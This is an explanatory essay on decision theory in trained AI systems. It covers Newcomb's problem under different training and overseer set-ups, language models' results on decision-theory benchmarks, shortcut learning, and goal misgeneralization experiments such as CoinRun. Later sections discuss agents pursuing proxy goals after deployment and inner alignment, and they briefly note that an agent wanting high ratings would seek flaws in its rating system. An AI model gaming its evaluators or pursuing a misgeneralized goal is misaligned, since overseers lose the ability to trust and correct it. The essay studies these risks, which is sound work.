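Causal decision theory holds the contents of the box fixed, just as it held the other program's choice fixed. If q is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

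In symbols, let s range over the facts that the action does not cause, such as the contents of the box, and let u(a, s) be the value of taking action a when s holds. Then

evidential value of a = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

causal value of a = Σ P(s) · u(a, s).

Evidential theorists point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1 million. Causal theorists reply that a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 took all the money in the boxes. The argument is unresolved. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of the philosophers who answered favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two.

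### Why ordinary decisions cannot select a theory

The two formulas differ only in that one uses P(s | a) where the other uses P(s). If the action provides no evidence about anything it doesn't cause, these probabilities are equal, and so are the sums.

The fruit grower's choice is like this. Growers cover their trees when it is cold, so in a whole winter's records, frost is more common on nights when the trees were covered. But a grower who has already read the thermometer learns nothing more about tonight's frost from deciding to cover the trees. Given the reading, P(frost | cover) = P(frost), and both theories recommend the same action.

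Training a learner on a million more decisions about frost, leaking pumps or loans would therefore not favor evidential over causal decision theory. More generally, two procedures can agree on all the training cases without computing the same thing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) argues that even a very capable system could keep a flaw in its decision theory for the same reason, since the flaw would seldom or never hurt its performance in typical situations.

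Adding predictors to the training problems doesn't guarantee that the theories will disagree either. Suppose the opaque box holds $1,001 instead of a million when the predictor expects one-boxing. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing has an evidential value of about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so both theories recommend two boxes. In general, if the prize is M and the predictor is right with probability p, the theories disagree only when M(2p − 1) is more than $1,000.

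### How the training set-up settles the choice

Suppose a learner consists of a single adjustable number x, its probability of taking one box. It has no beliefs about predictors and no concept of a cause. It plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly while a training procedure adjusts x. The behavior it learns depends on the procedure and on what the predictor can foresee.

If the predictor foresees each action with 99% accuracy, rounds of one-boxing pay $990,000 on average and rounds of two-boxing pay $11,000. A learner that repeats whatever has paid best will end up taking one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran ordinary reinforcement learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and the learners came to choose the action with the highest expected payout.

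The result changes if the predictor knows x but cannot foresee the random draw that picks the action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), consider this version more realistic for AI, since someone who has a program's source code may know its action probabilities without knowing its next random number. In their version, the predictor fills the box with probability x. At x = 0.9, one-boxing pays $900,000 on average and two-boxing pays $901,000. Two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage at every other value of x, so a learner that compares the two actions keeps lowering x until it always takes both boxes. If it starts at x = 0.9, its average earnings fall from about $900,000 a round to $1,000.

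By contrast, a learner that compares whole policies moves x towards 1 against this same predictor. It might play many rounds at x = 0.6, then many at x = 0.7, and keep the setting that paid more. The average payout per round is $1,000 + $999,000 × x, so x = 0.7 pays almost $100,000 more.

Finally, a training program could open both boxes after every round and score the action by its payoff minus what the other action would have paid. Two-boxing then always scores +$1,000 and one-boxing −$1,000, so the learner will end up taking both boxes even if the predictor is never wrong.

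| What the predictor foresees | What training compares | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Payouts of the actions taken | One box |
| The policy only | Payouts of the actions taken | Two boxes |
| The policy only | Payouts of whole policies | One box |
| Either | Each action with its alternative, contents held fixed | Two boxes |

Whether they take one box or two, the learners are not applying evidential or causal decision theory, because each learner is a single number, which cannot encode either theory. A large network could encode both, but its training rewards the same thing, and a habit of making the rewarded choice would earn as much reward as reasoning to it.

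Comparing actions favours two-boxing because the learner explores. MacDermott and colleagues note that estimating causal expected utility takes something like a randomized trial, in which an outsider assigns actions that the predictor could not have foreseen. Estimating evidential expected utility only requires observing what happens to similar agents who choose for themselves. A learner that picks its actions at random, facing a predictor that can't see the random draw, is in effect running such a trial on itself.

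Common methods for training language models compare actions too. They compare the scores of responses sampled from the same policy, so if a simulated predictor responds only to that policy, two-boxing responses will on average earn $1,000 more than the others. Redwood Research has published an argument that models which pursue reward for its own sake will probably inherit causal behaviour from the training algorithm, but that the pressure may be very weak unless training involves several agents.

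### What value-based learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues proved general results about value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. A company might test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days and find that careful driving is better. But once the cars are common and known to be careful, other drivers may start cutting them off. The reward then depends on the car's known policy as well as its action at a given moment.

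The central concept is ratifiability. Let q(a | π) be the expected payoff of action a when the world is responding to policy π. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest q(a | π) of any available action. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because when the predictor expects it, taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the predictor expects two-boxing, switching to one box would pay nothing, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

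Bell and colleagues show that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action it rates highest, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If another action were better under that policy, the learner would eventually rate that action higher and change its policy. The result also applies to neural networks, provided their estimates become accurate. But a learner must keep exploring forever to get accurate estimates of actions it would otherwise leave untried. If it stops early, it could keep taking one box because it never learns how much taking two would pay.

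A ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will choose and is waiting there. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. Many learners take their top-rated action except for occasional random exploration, so they can't keep to that policy. Such a learner goes to one city until it rates the other higher, then switches, and never settles.

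Learners that mix their actions more smoothly can do better. In an uneven version of the problem, where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, these learners reliably found that policy if their randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and any learner that comes close to that policy then moves away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

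Some decision theorists hold that a choice is rational only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once one has decided on it. A value-based learner chooses using only running averages of past payoffs, but an observer who saw it settle on taking both boxes could easily conclude that it had adopted this doctrine.

A programmer can also write a decision rule into the learner. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did so in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent keeps sets of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across them. It finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The demonstration covers only small, one-step problems, but anyone can read in the code why the agent takes one box, which they couldn't learn from a trained network's score.

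### An agent and its overseer

In many systems, an overseer, either a person or a program, judges what the agent did and rewards it accordingly. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that such a system contains two decision theories. The overseer uses one to estimate how good an action was, and the agent uses the other to predict which action will earn the most reward. Which one determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees.

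Suppose first that the overseer sees the money. The reward is then the payout, whatever decision theory the overseer holds. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two, so it takes one. A causal agent that thinks there is a 50% chance the million is there expects $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking two, so it takes both.

Suppose the overseer sees only the action and estimates the payout from it. An evidential overseer gives a reward of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. The agent's action directly causes its reward, so even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer with the same 50% belief gives rewards of 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes.

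| Overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payout | Evidential | Either | One box |
| The payout | Causal | Either | Two boxes |
| The action only | Either | Evidential | One box |
| The action only | Either | Causal | Two boxes |

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows one of the two theories, so the analysis doesn't describe how an agent would learn either theory. It does show that an agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to the theory it follows. A causal agent under an evidential overseer always takes one box, but would start taking both if the overseer could see the money.

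A grader that marks a language model's written answers to Newcomb questions is like an overseer that assigns rewards without seeing the results, because there is no money to look at. If the grader marks "one box" as correct, the model learns to write "one box" because the grader's decision theory favors that answer. Oesterheld suggests that designers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have it assign rewards before it observes the results, though this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning.

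### What language models do

In December 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers introduced a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that tests how well a model reasons about them separately from which decision theory its answers favour. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes the current version, DTBench, as having 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Capability questions have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. Attitude questions, such as whether to take one box, have no agreed answer, and the benchmark measures how often a model's answers agree with evidential decision theory.

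In the 2024 results, models that did better on the capability questions and on general tests were also more likely to take one box. The pattern continued in 2026, when Anthropic reported in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential theory.

This could mean that better reasoners find the evidential argument convincing, that they have absorbed more of the online writing that favours one-boxing, or that training rewarded answers that sound cooperative. The capability questions narrow down these explanations somewhat, because a model that answers them well can derive what each theory recommends. But good answers don't show that the model uses this ability when it makes its own choice.

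Some of the questions behind the attitude score also test something else. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of the model's published evaluations, Emery Cooper reviewed the answers in which Opus 4.7 departed from evidential theory and found that sixteen of the partial departures came from such questions. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn causal behaviour. "No" counts as the causal answer, but an evidential theorist might also think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

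*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a small, informal test from early 2026, reports that seven leading models all took one box in the standard Newcomb problem. When the author lowered the prize to $1,001 to test the reasoning behind that choice, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two. This doesn't prove that the others were following a fixed rule, because the question did not state the predictor's accuracy, and one box still wins by a dollar against a perfect predictor. That explanation fits Grok 4 less well, because it calculated about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two but still took one box, which neither evidential nor causal decision theory recommends.

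A larger experiment, in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), varied the strength of the evidence. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at the highest scores.

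An evidential reasoner should switch from defecting to cooperating when the other player is likely enough to make the same choice, and the payoffs should determine how likely that is. In the earlier example of two identical programs, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.75. If the other player instead matches with probability s and otherwise defects regardless, defecting is always worth 1, and the threshold falls to 0.5. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in models' written reasoning, though the second was more common.

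They also found that the models' choices shifted fairly predictably when the payoffs changed, and that longer reasoning brought those choices closer to a formal model of similarity-based reasoning. A fixed habit of cooperating with similar agents would not produce that. Other findings fit evidential reasoning less well. Some models cooperated less when the same information was described in terms of differences instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated after hearing only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. A random number is no evidence about the other player, unless the model expects that player to react to the number in the same way. These models may be responding partly to the word "similarity" instead of to the probability that the other player will choose as they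 do.

### Telling a theory from a habit

A model that takes one box might be reasoning evidentially, or it might have just learned "take one box". It might also be following functional decision theory, which chooses the best decision rule for every copy or prediction of the agent to follow. Functional and evidential decision theory agree on the standard problem, but the three possibilities can lead to different choices in other cases.

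| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional | "Take one box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize $1,000,000, accuracy 99% | One | Two | One | One |
| Prize $1,001, accuracy 99% | Two | Two | Two | One |
| Prize $3,000, accuracy 60% | Two | Two | Two | One |
| Prize $3,000, accuracy 70% | One | Two | One | One |
| Both boxes transparent, million visible | Two | Two | One | One |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | No answer |
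| Smoking lesion, no warning signs | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke | No answer |

The two rows with a $3,000 prize are useful because the evidential answer changes between them. At 60% accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of $1,800 and taking both has an expected value of $2,200. At 70%, the values are $2,100 and $1,900. The answer switches at an accuracy of two thirds. A model that finds the switching point for many different prizes is at least doing the right arithmetic for these box problems.

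The smoking lesion problem, which unlike Newcomb's problem has no boxes or predictor, imagines a world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, identifies this as confounding: smokers get more cancer than non-smokers, but making everyone smoke would not raise the rate. Suppose smoking is worth $1,000 to someone, cancer would cost them $1,000,000, and 20% of smokers get cancer compared with 2% of non-smokers. Smoking is then evidence of an extra expected loss of $180,000, so a simple evidential reasoner abstains, while a causal reasoner smokes and gains $1,000.

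A model that takes one box and also smokes may still be reasoning evidentially. Casper describes the tickle defence, which holds that the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke. Someone who has noticed the urge already has the evidence, just as the grower has already read the thermometer, so deciding to smoke gives them no further evidence of the lesion. The test therefore has to specify that the agent can detect no urge or other sign of the lesion before choosing. In the informal test of early 2026, all the models that answered chose to smoke. They could have been following functional theory, following evidential theory with the tickle defence, or recalling the usual textbook answer. One DTBench question resembles a version of the lesion problem in which, by Cooper's analysis, evidential and functional theory both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent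 of abstaining.

A model that takes both boxes needs a separate control, in which the predictor fills the opaque box after seeing what the person took. The choice then causes the contents, so a causal reasoner takes only the opaque box, while a model that has only learned "take both" will still take both.

A convincing test would use unfamiliar stories and new numbers, because the famous cases appear so often in models' training text. A researcher could train a model only on box problems, with prizes and accuracies on both sides of the point where the recommended choice changes, and then test it on a prisoner's dilemma that states the probability of a matching choice. A model that had learned to weigh outcomes by their probability given its action should switch to cooperation at the probability implied by the new payoffs. A model that had learned a formula for boxes could answer every training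 problem correctly and still have no consistent switching point in the new game.

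## Why shortcuts fail on new cases, and the link to goal misgeneralization

A learner trained on box problems might pick up a formula for boxes or a general way of weighing outcomes. Which one it picks up depends on the cues in its training cases, the variety of those cases, the network's architecture and what the network learned earlier. Researchers have studied these influences mainly in image classifiers and agents that play simple games. Some of the agents kept their skills in new situations but used them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

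### Why training settles on one rule

A shortcut relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines the problem for robots that follow instructions given in words. Suppose the cloth on the table is red whenever the instruction is to pick up the cup, and blue whenever it is to open the drawer. A robot that looks at the cloth and ignores the instruction will do every training task correctly. A researcher can expose this shortcut by swapping the cloths. The paper counts how often a robot then attempts the task that matches the cloth, which distinguishes robots that follow the cue from robots that fail for other reasons, such as dropping the cup.

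When several cues would work, networks tend to use the simplest one. In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and the simple feature alone was enough to predict the label. Scrambling the complex features after training didn't change the network's score, but scrambling the simple one lowered it to chance. Such networks could learn the complex features with perfect accuracy, so the cause wasn't a lack of capacity.

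Networks can even rely on a less reliable cue because it is easier to pick up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how reliable a feature was and how available it was, for example by making one object take up more of the picture. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied more on the less reliable feature, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a small network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, which is hard to learn because neither input is informative alone. A simpler, misleading feature also predicts the label, and during training it eventually suppresses the true one. These effects probably occur because an easy cue lowers the loss, leaving little gradient for learning harder ones. But networks don't always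 end up relying on the cue they learn first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes image classifiers that learned colour first but came to rely on shape.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when more data will help. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The description consists of a rule and whatever corrections the rule needs. Its length, apart from a part that is the same for every rule, is

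L + N · d,

where L is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of cases and d is the average number of extra bits per case that the rule's errors require. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits and wastes 0.03 bits per case, while the intended rule takes 200 bits and wastes none. The shortcut gives the shorter description up to 6,000 cases. More varied cases, on which the shortcut wastes 0.3 bits, would bring the switch forward to 600. But if the shortcut makes no errors in training, as with the pump controller, d is zero and no amount of similar data will bring about a switch.

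Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of coloured, watermarked digits, and the features their networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that more data can do harm, because with enough examples networks benefit from memorizing complicated cues specific to the sources of the training data, such as the watermarks, and these cues fail on data from a new source.

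### Rare cases and average loss

A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on cases that are rare in training. If these cases make up a share α of the training distribution, and the average loss is within ε of the lowest possible, the average excess loss on the rare cases can be as high as ε/α. For ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.01 when α is one in ten, but 10 when α is one in 10,000. When α is zero, there is no limit. At costs (2, 3), the pump controller's shortcut loses an average of 0.28 more than the correct rule. If one training case in 10,000 had those costs, the shortcut would add only about 0.00003 to an average loss of roughly 0.43.

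In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about goals. They consider a true goal and a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training situations. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the share of training situations that could expose the proxy is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, then some policy within that tolerance fully pursues the proxy after deployment, at the expense of the true goal. The theorem shows that training could return such a policy, but not how likely this is.

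Testing on fresh cases from the training distribution is a weak safeguard against shortcuts. If one case in 10,000 would expose a shortcut, a test of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including one. Maier and colleagues argue that inputs that cause failures will persist as models and datasets grow, because no finite sample fully captures the real distribution. Their argument gives good reason to expect such inputs to exist, but it doesn't establish how often a deployed system will encounter them.

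### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

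The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they did not ignore it entirely.

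The agent may have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, because the coin was also always beside a wall. The agent's network had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the same reward, with the actor going right and the critic valuing the wall.

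In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which required a key. Langosco and colleagues trained them in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, far more than they could use. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

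*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization in a way that also applies outside reinforcement learning. It occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. A model counts as capable of a task here if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

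One of their examples shows the difference between losing a skill and misusing it. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training a second player always visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow that player. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It kept following even though it could observe those penalties. An agent that moved at random would have done better, usually scoring 0 or 1.

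Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Without training it further, they gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. It could clearly do the sum, but all ten examples fit a rule to ask a question first.

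### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

If training history shapes what an agent pursues, it may be possible to predict an agent's goals from its history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Twelve agents trained on one goal each and 96 trained on two in sequence, giving 108 training histories for the main analysis. They later added 190 agents whose training also included objects that earned no reward.

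They tested every agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Adding one colour and two shapes that had never been goals gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 rounds with each pair.

Nothing in training determined what an agent should do when faced with, say, a blue ring and a green diamond, so its choices might have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent. Their model gives the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

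1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Under this model, an agent that usually chooses A over B and B over C must also usually choose A over C. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over all 298 agents and leaving out near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences between objects they had never had to compare in training. The scores summarize choices, like the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and need not exist anywhere in the network.

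Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, mostly pursued crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mostly pursued red things. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line also favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new feature stayed weak. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

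Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simulation that has ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. It uses these numbers to calculate a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. When there is only one object in the maze, training raises that object's value towards a fixed level and then stops. Suppose that this level is 1, all values start at zero, and colour and shape gain value equally fast. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.5. Red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. An agent trained only on red crosses would value cross at 0.5. In this example, the agent trained in two stages would prefer a red diamond, worth 1.25, to the red cross it was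 trained on last, worth 1.

The full simulation also has 57 settings, shared by all agents, which mostly control how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another. The table compares the full simulation with some alternatives. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

| Prediction method | Average error |
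|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Simulation of the last training stage only | 0.204 |
| Simulation of all stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full simulation | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

Earlier stages matter, but their order makes little difference overall because it has a strong effect only when the goals share a feature. The full simulation predicted the preferred object correctly for 87.7% of pairs. This somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the settings were fitted to the same data, and excluding rounds in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.0%. On training histories held out from the fitting, the average error was still only 0.153. Settings fitted to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than assuming equal probabilities did.

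These results come from one architecture and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. Brown and Young's experiments do not test whether decision rules behave similarly. If they do, a model whose existing habit usually gives the right answer might learn little from later training on expected utility, because the habit would leave few errors to correct.

### Wrong goals and wrong procedures

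A system's goal determines which outcomes it favours, and its decision procedure determines how it turns beliefs and values into a choice. Training can get either one wrong. Suppose that throughout training, covering the fruit grower's trees costs $500 and frost would destroy 500 kilograms of fruit that sells for $2 a kilogram. The controller should then cover the trees when the chance of frost is above 50%.

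A controller could have the right goal, saving money, but use a wrong procedure that treats the more likely outcome as certain. Another could weigh probabilities correctly but have the wrong goal, valuing each kilogram of fruit at $2 whatever the market price. Both make the right choices in training, and so does a controller with both faults. The table shows what happens when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

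| Goal | Procedure | Covering falls to $200, 30% chance of frost | Fruit falls to $0.80 a kilogram, 60% chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Cover | Leave bare |
| Right | Wrong | Leave bare (error) | Leave bare |
| Wrong | Right | Cover | Cover (error) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Leave bare (error) | Cover (error) |

A wrong procedure often looks like incompetence, as when the controller risks a $1,000 crop at a 30% chance of frost to save $200, whereas a controller with a wrong goal can look skilled because it protects the fruit efficiently and the only problem is that the fruit isn't worth protecting. If the controller always knew whether frost was coming, the wrong procedure of treating the likelier outcome as certain would cause no errors, but a controller with the wrong goal would still pay $500 to protect $400 worth of fruit.

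The distinction is less clear when an observer sees only choices, as with the two pump controllers whose different beliefs and costs led to identical choices. Langosco and colleagues propose a partial test for competence that compares a path's probability under an agent pursuing some goal with its probability under a policy that isn't optimizing anything. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

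These experiments support the argument about decision-theoretic criteria mainly by analogy. They show that gradient descent can produce an agent that pursues a proxy even when every reward is correct, but the agents had to learn what to pursue and hardly needed to weigh how likely outcomes were against how bad they would be. The fine-tuned language models that chose badly when problems were framed in unfamiliar ways are closer to the case the argument is about.

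### Whether a network should adopt its loss as a goal

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered networks that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. Training selects a network for its low loss, but the network's objective may only have correlated with low loss during training. They used the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the network's objective match the loss. Outer alignment is the separate problem of finding a loss that matches what the designers want.

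A network of this kind could have a sound decision procedure and the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralization can occur without internal search, and that their experiments do not demonstrate such search. An agent that had learned to go right without searching would also run past the coin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that even intensive training on an exact loss does not make a network represent that loss internally and keep pursuing it in new conditions. His main evidence is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who use contraception. He also claims that training can correct a false belief, because it leads to bad predictions, but never corrects a goal that fits the loss on every training case. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new conditions better than its goals.

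The contrast is partly a matter of degree, because training corrects a false belief only when it causes a bad prediction. A decision procedure falls somewhere in between. There is a correct way to weigh given probabilities and costs, but training corrects an error in the weighing only if the training cases include a cost ratio that exposes it.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Alex Turner replies that designers shouldn't want a network to adopt its loss as a goal. Turner compares a loss function, which shapes the computations in a network, to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. An animal trainer, for example, may reward an early step towards a trick without caring about that step for its own sake. Turner also thinks making an agent care about its evaluations would be dangerous. Unlike an agent that wanted diamonds,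 an agent that wanted high ratings for its plans to make diamonds would have a reason to look for flaws in the rating system.

Turner considers the evolutionary analogy weak, and prefers to compare training with how people acquire values during their lives. The brain's reward system shapes those values, but people come to care about their friends or their work, not just the reward signal. On this view, a mismatch between a network's loss and what the network ends up pursuing is normal and can be harmless.

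Yudkowsky and Turner agree that a low loss doesn't show that a network has adopted the loss as its goal, but they disagree about whether it needs to. Turner's reply removes one worry about training on expected utility, since a model could learn to weigh outcomes well without wanting a high training score. But the model could still learn a shortcut instead. In CoinRun, training with a correct reward produced the wrong computation, so anyone who wants a model to weigh outcomes still has to check whether training has taught it to.

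### Better training cases and better feedback

The most obvious remedy is to train on some cases in which the shortcut and the criterion disagree. In CoinRun, including such cases in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement, but the share needed varies by task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games in which a proxy goal usually matched the true one. When levels were chosen at random, the two goals had to conflict in about 10% of levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in two of the games, and in about 1% in the third.

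They then compared random selection with methods that select levels on which the agent has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. If an agent heads for the corner of a maze when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, so the program selects more levels like that one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within ε of its minimum, the agent's average reward will be within ε of the best possible under any distribution of the available levels.

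Real training methods did not meet that guarantee but usually did better than random selection. The strongest version, which calculated regret exactly and made small edits to difficult levels, worked in all three games at every positive share of conflicting levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the program instead estimated regret from the agent's past results, the same method did worse than random selection in the game with keys and chests. The agent seldom achieved a high reward by chance in that game, so the program underestimated the reward that was possible. When the original set had no conflicting levels, training succeeded only if the edits could create them.

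Always selecting the levels with the highest regret can also stall learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that some regret may be unavoidable. Once the agent's regret is no higher than this unavoidable amount on any level, the program keeps returning to levels where the agent cannot improve and neglects others where it could still learn. The paper's revised method continues to improve the agent on those other levels.

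This approach suits expected-utility problems with stated probabilities and costs, because a program can calculate the exact regret of any choice. A search for high regret would quickly find cases where the pump controller's shortcut fails. For example, with costs (9, 10) and a 0.1 probability of a leak, the shortcut has an expected cost of 8.1, while the better choice has an expected cost of 1. Real decisions seldom come with known probabilities, so the program would have to estimate regret, which was the weak point in the maze experiments.

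Another option is to score the steps that lead to an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. In separate runs, they added an irrelevant tag or instruction to all the factual questions. When they later added one of these tags, which looked like a web index label, to simple mathematics problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%, so scoring only the final answers would barely have revealed the problem.

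The shortcut formed only for the search tool. The model improved steadily on factual questions during training but made little progress in mathematics, and tags on the mathematics problems did not make it overuse Python. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model must learn to use a tool well before it can associate that tool with a misleading cue. That conclusion is tentative because the comparison covers only two tools. The wording of the cue also mattered. Tags that suggested programming raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points when attached to factual questions in training.

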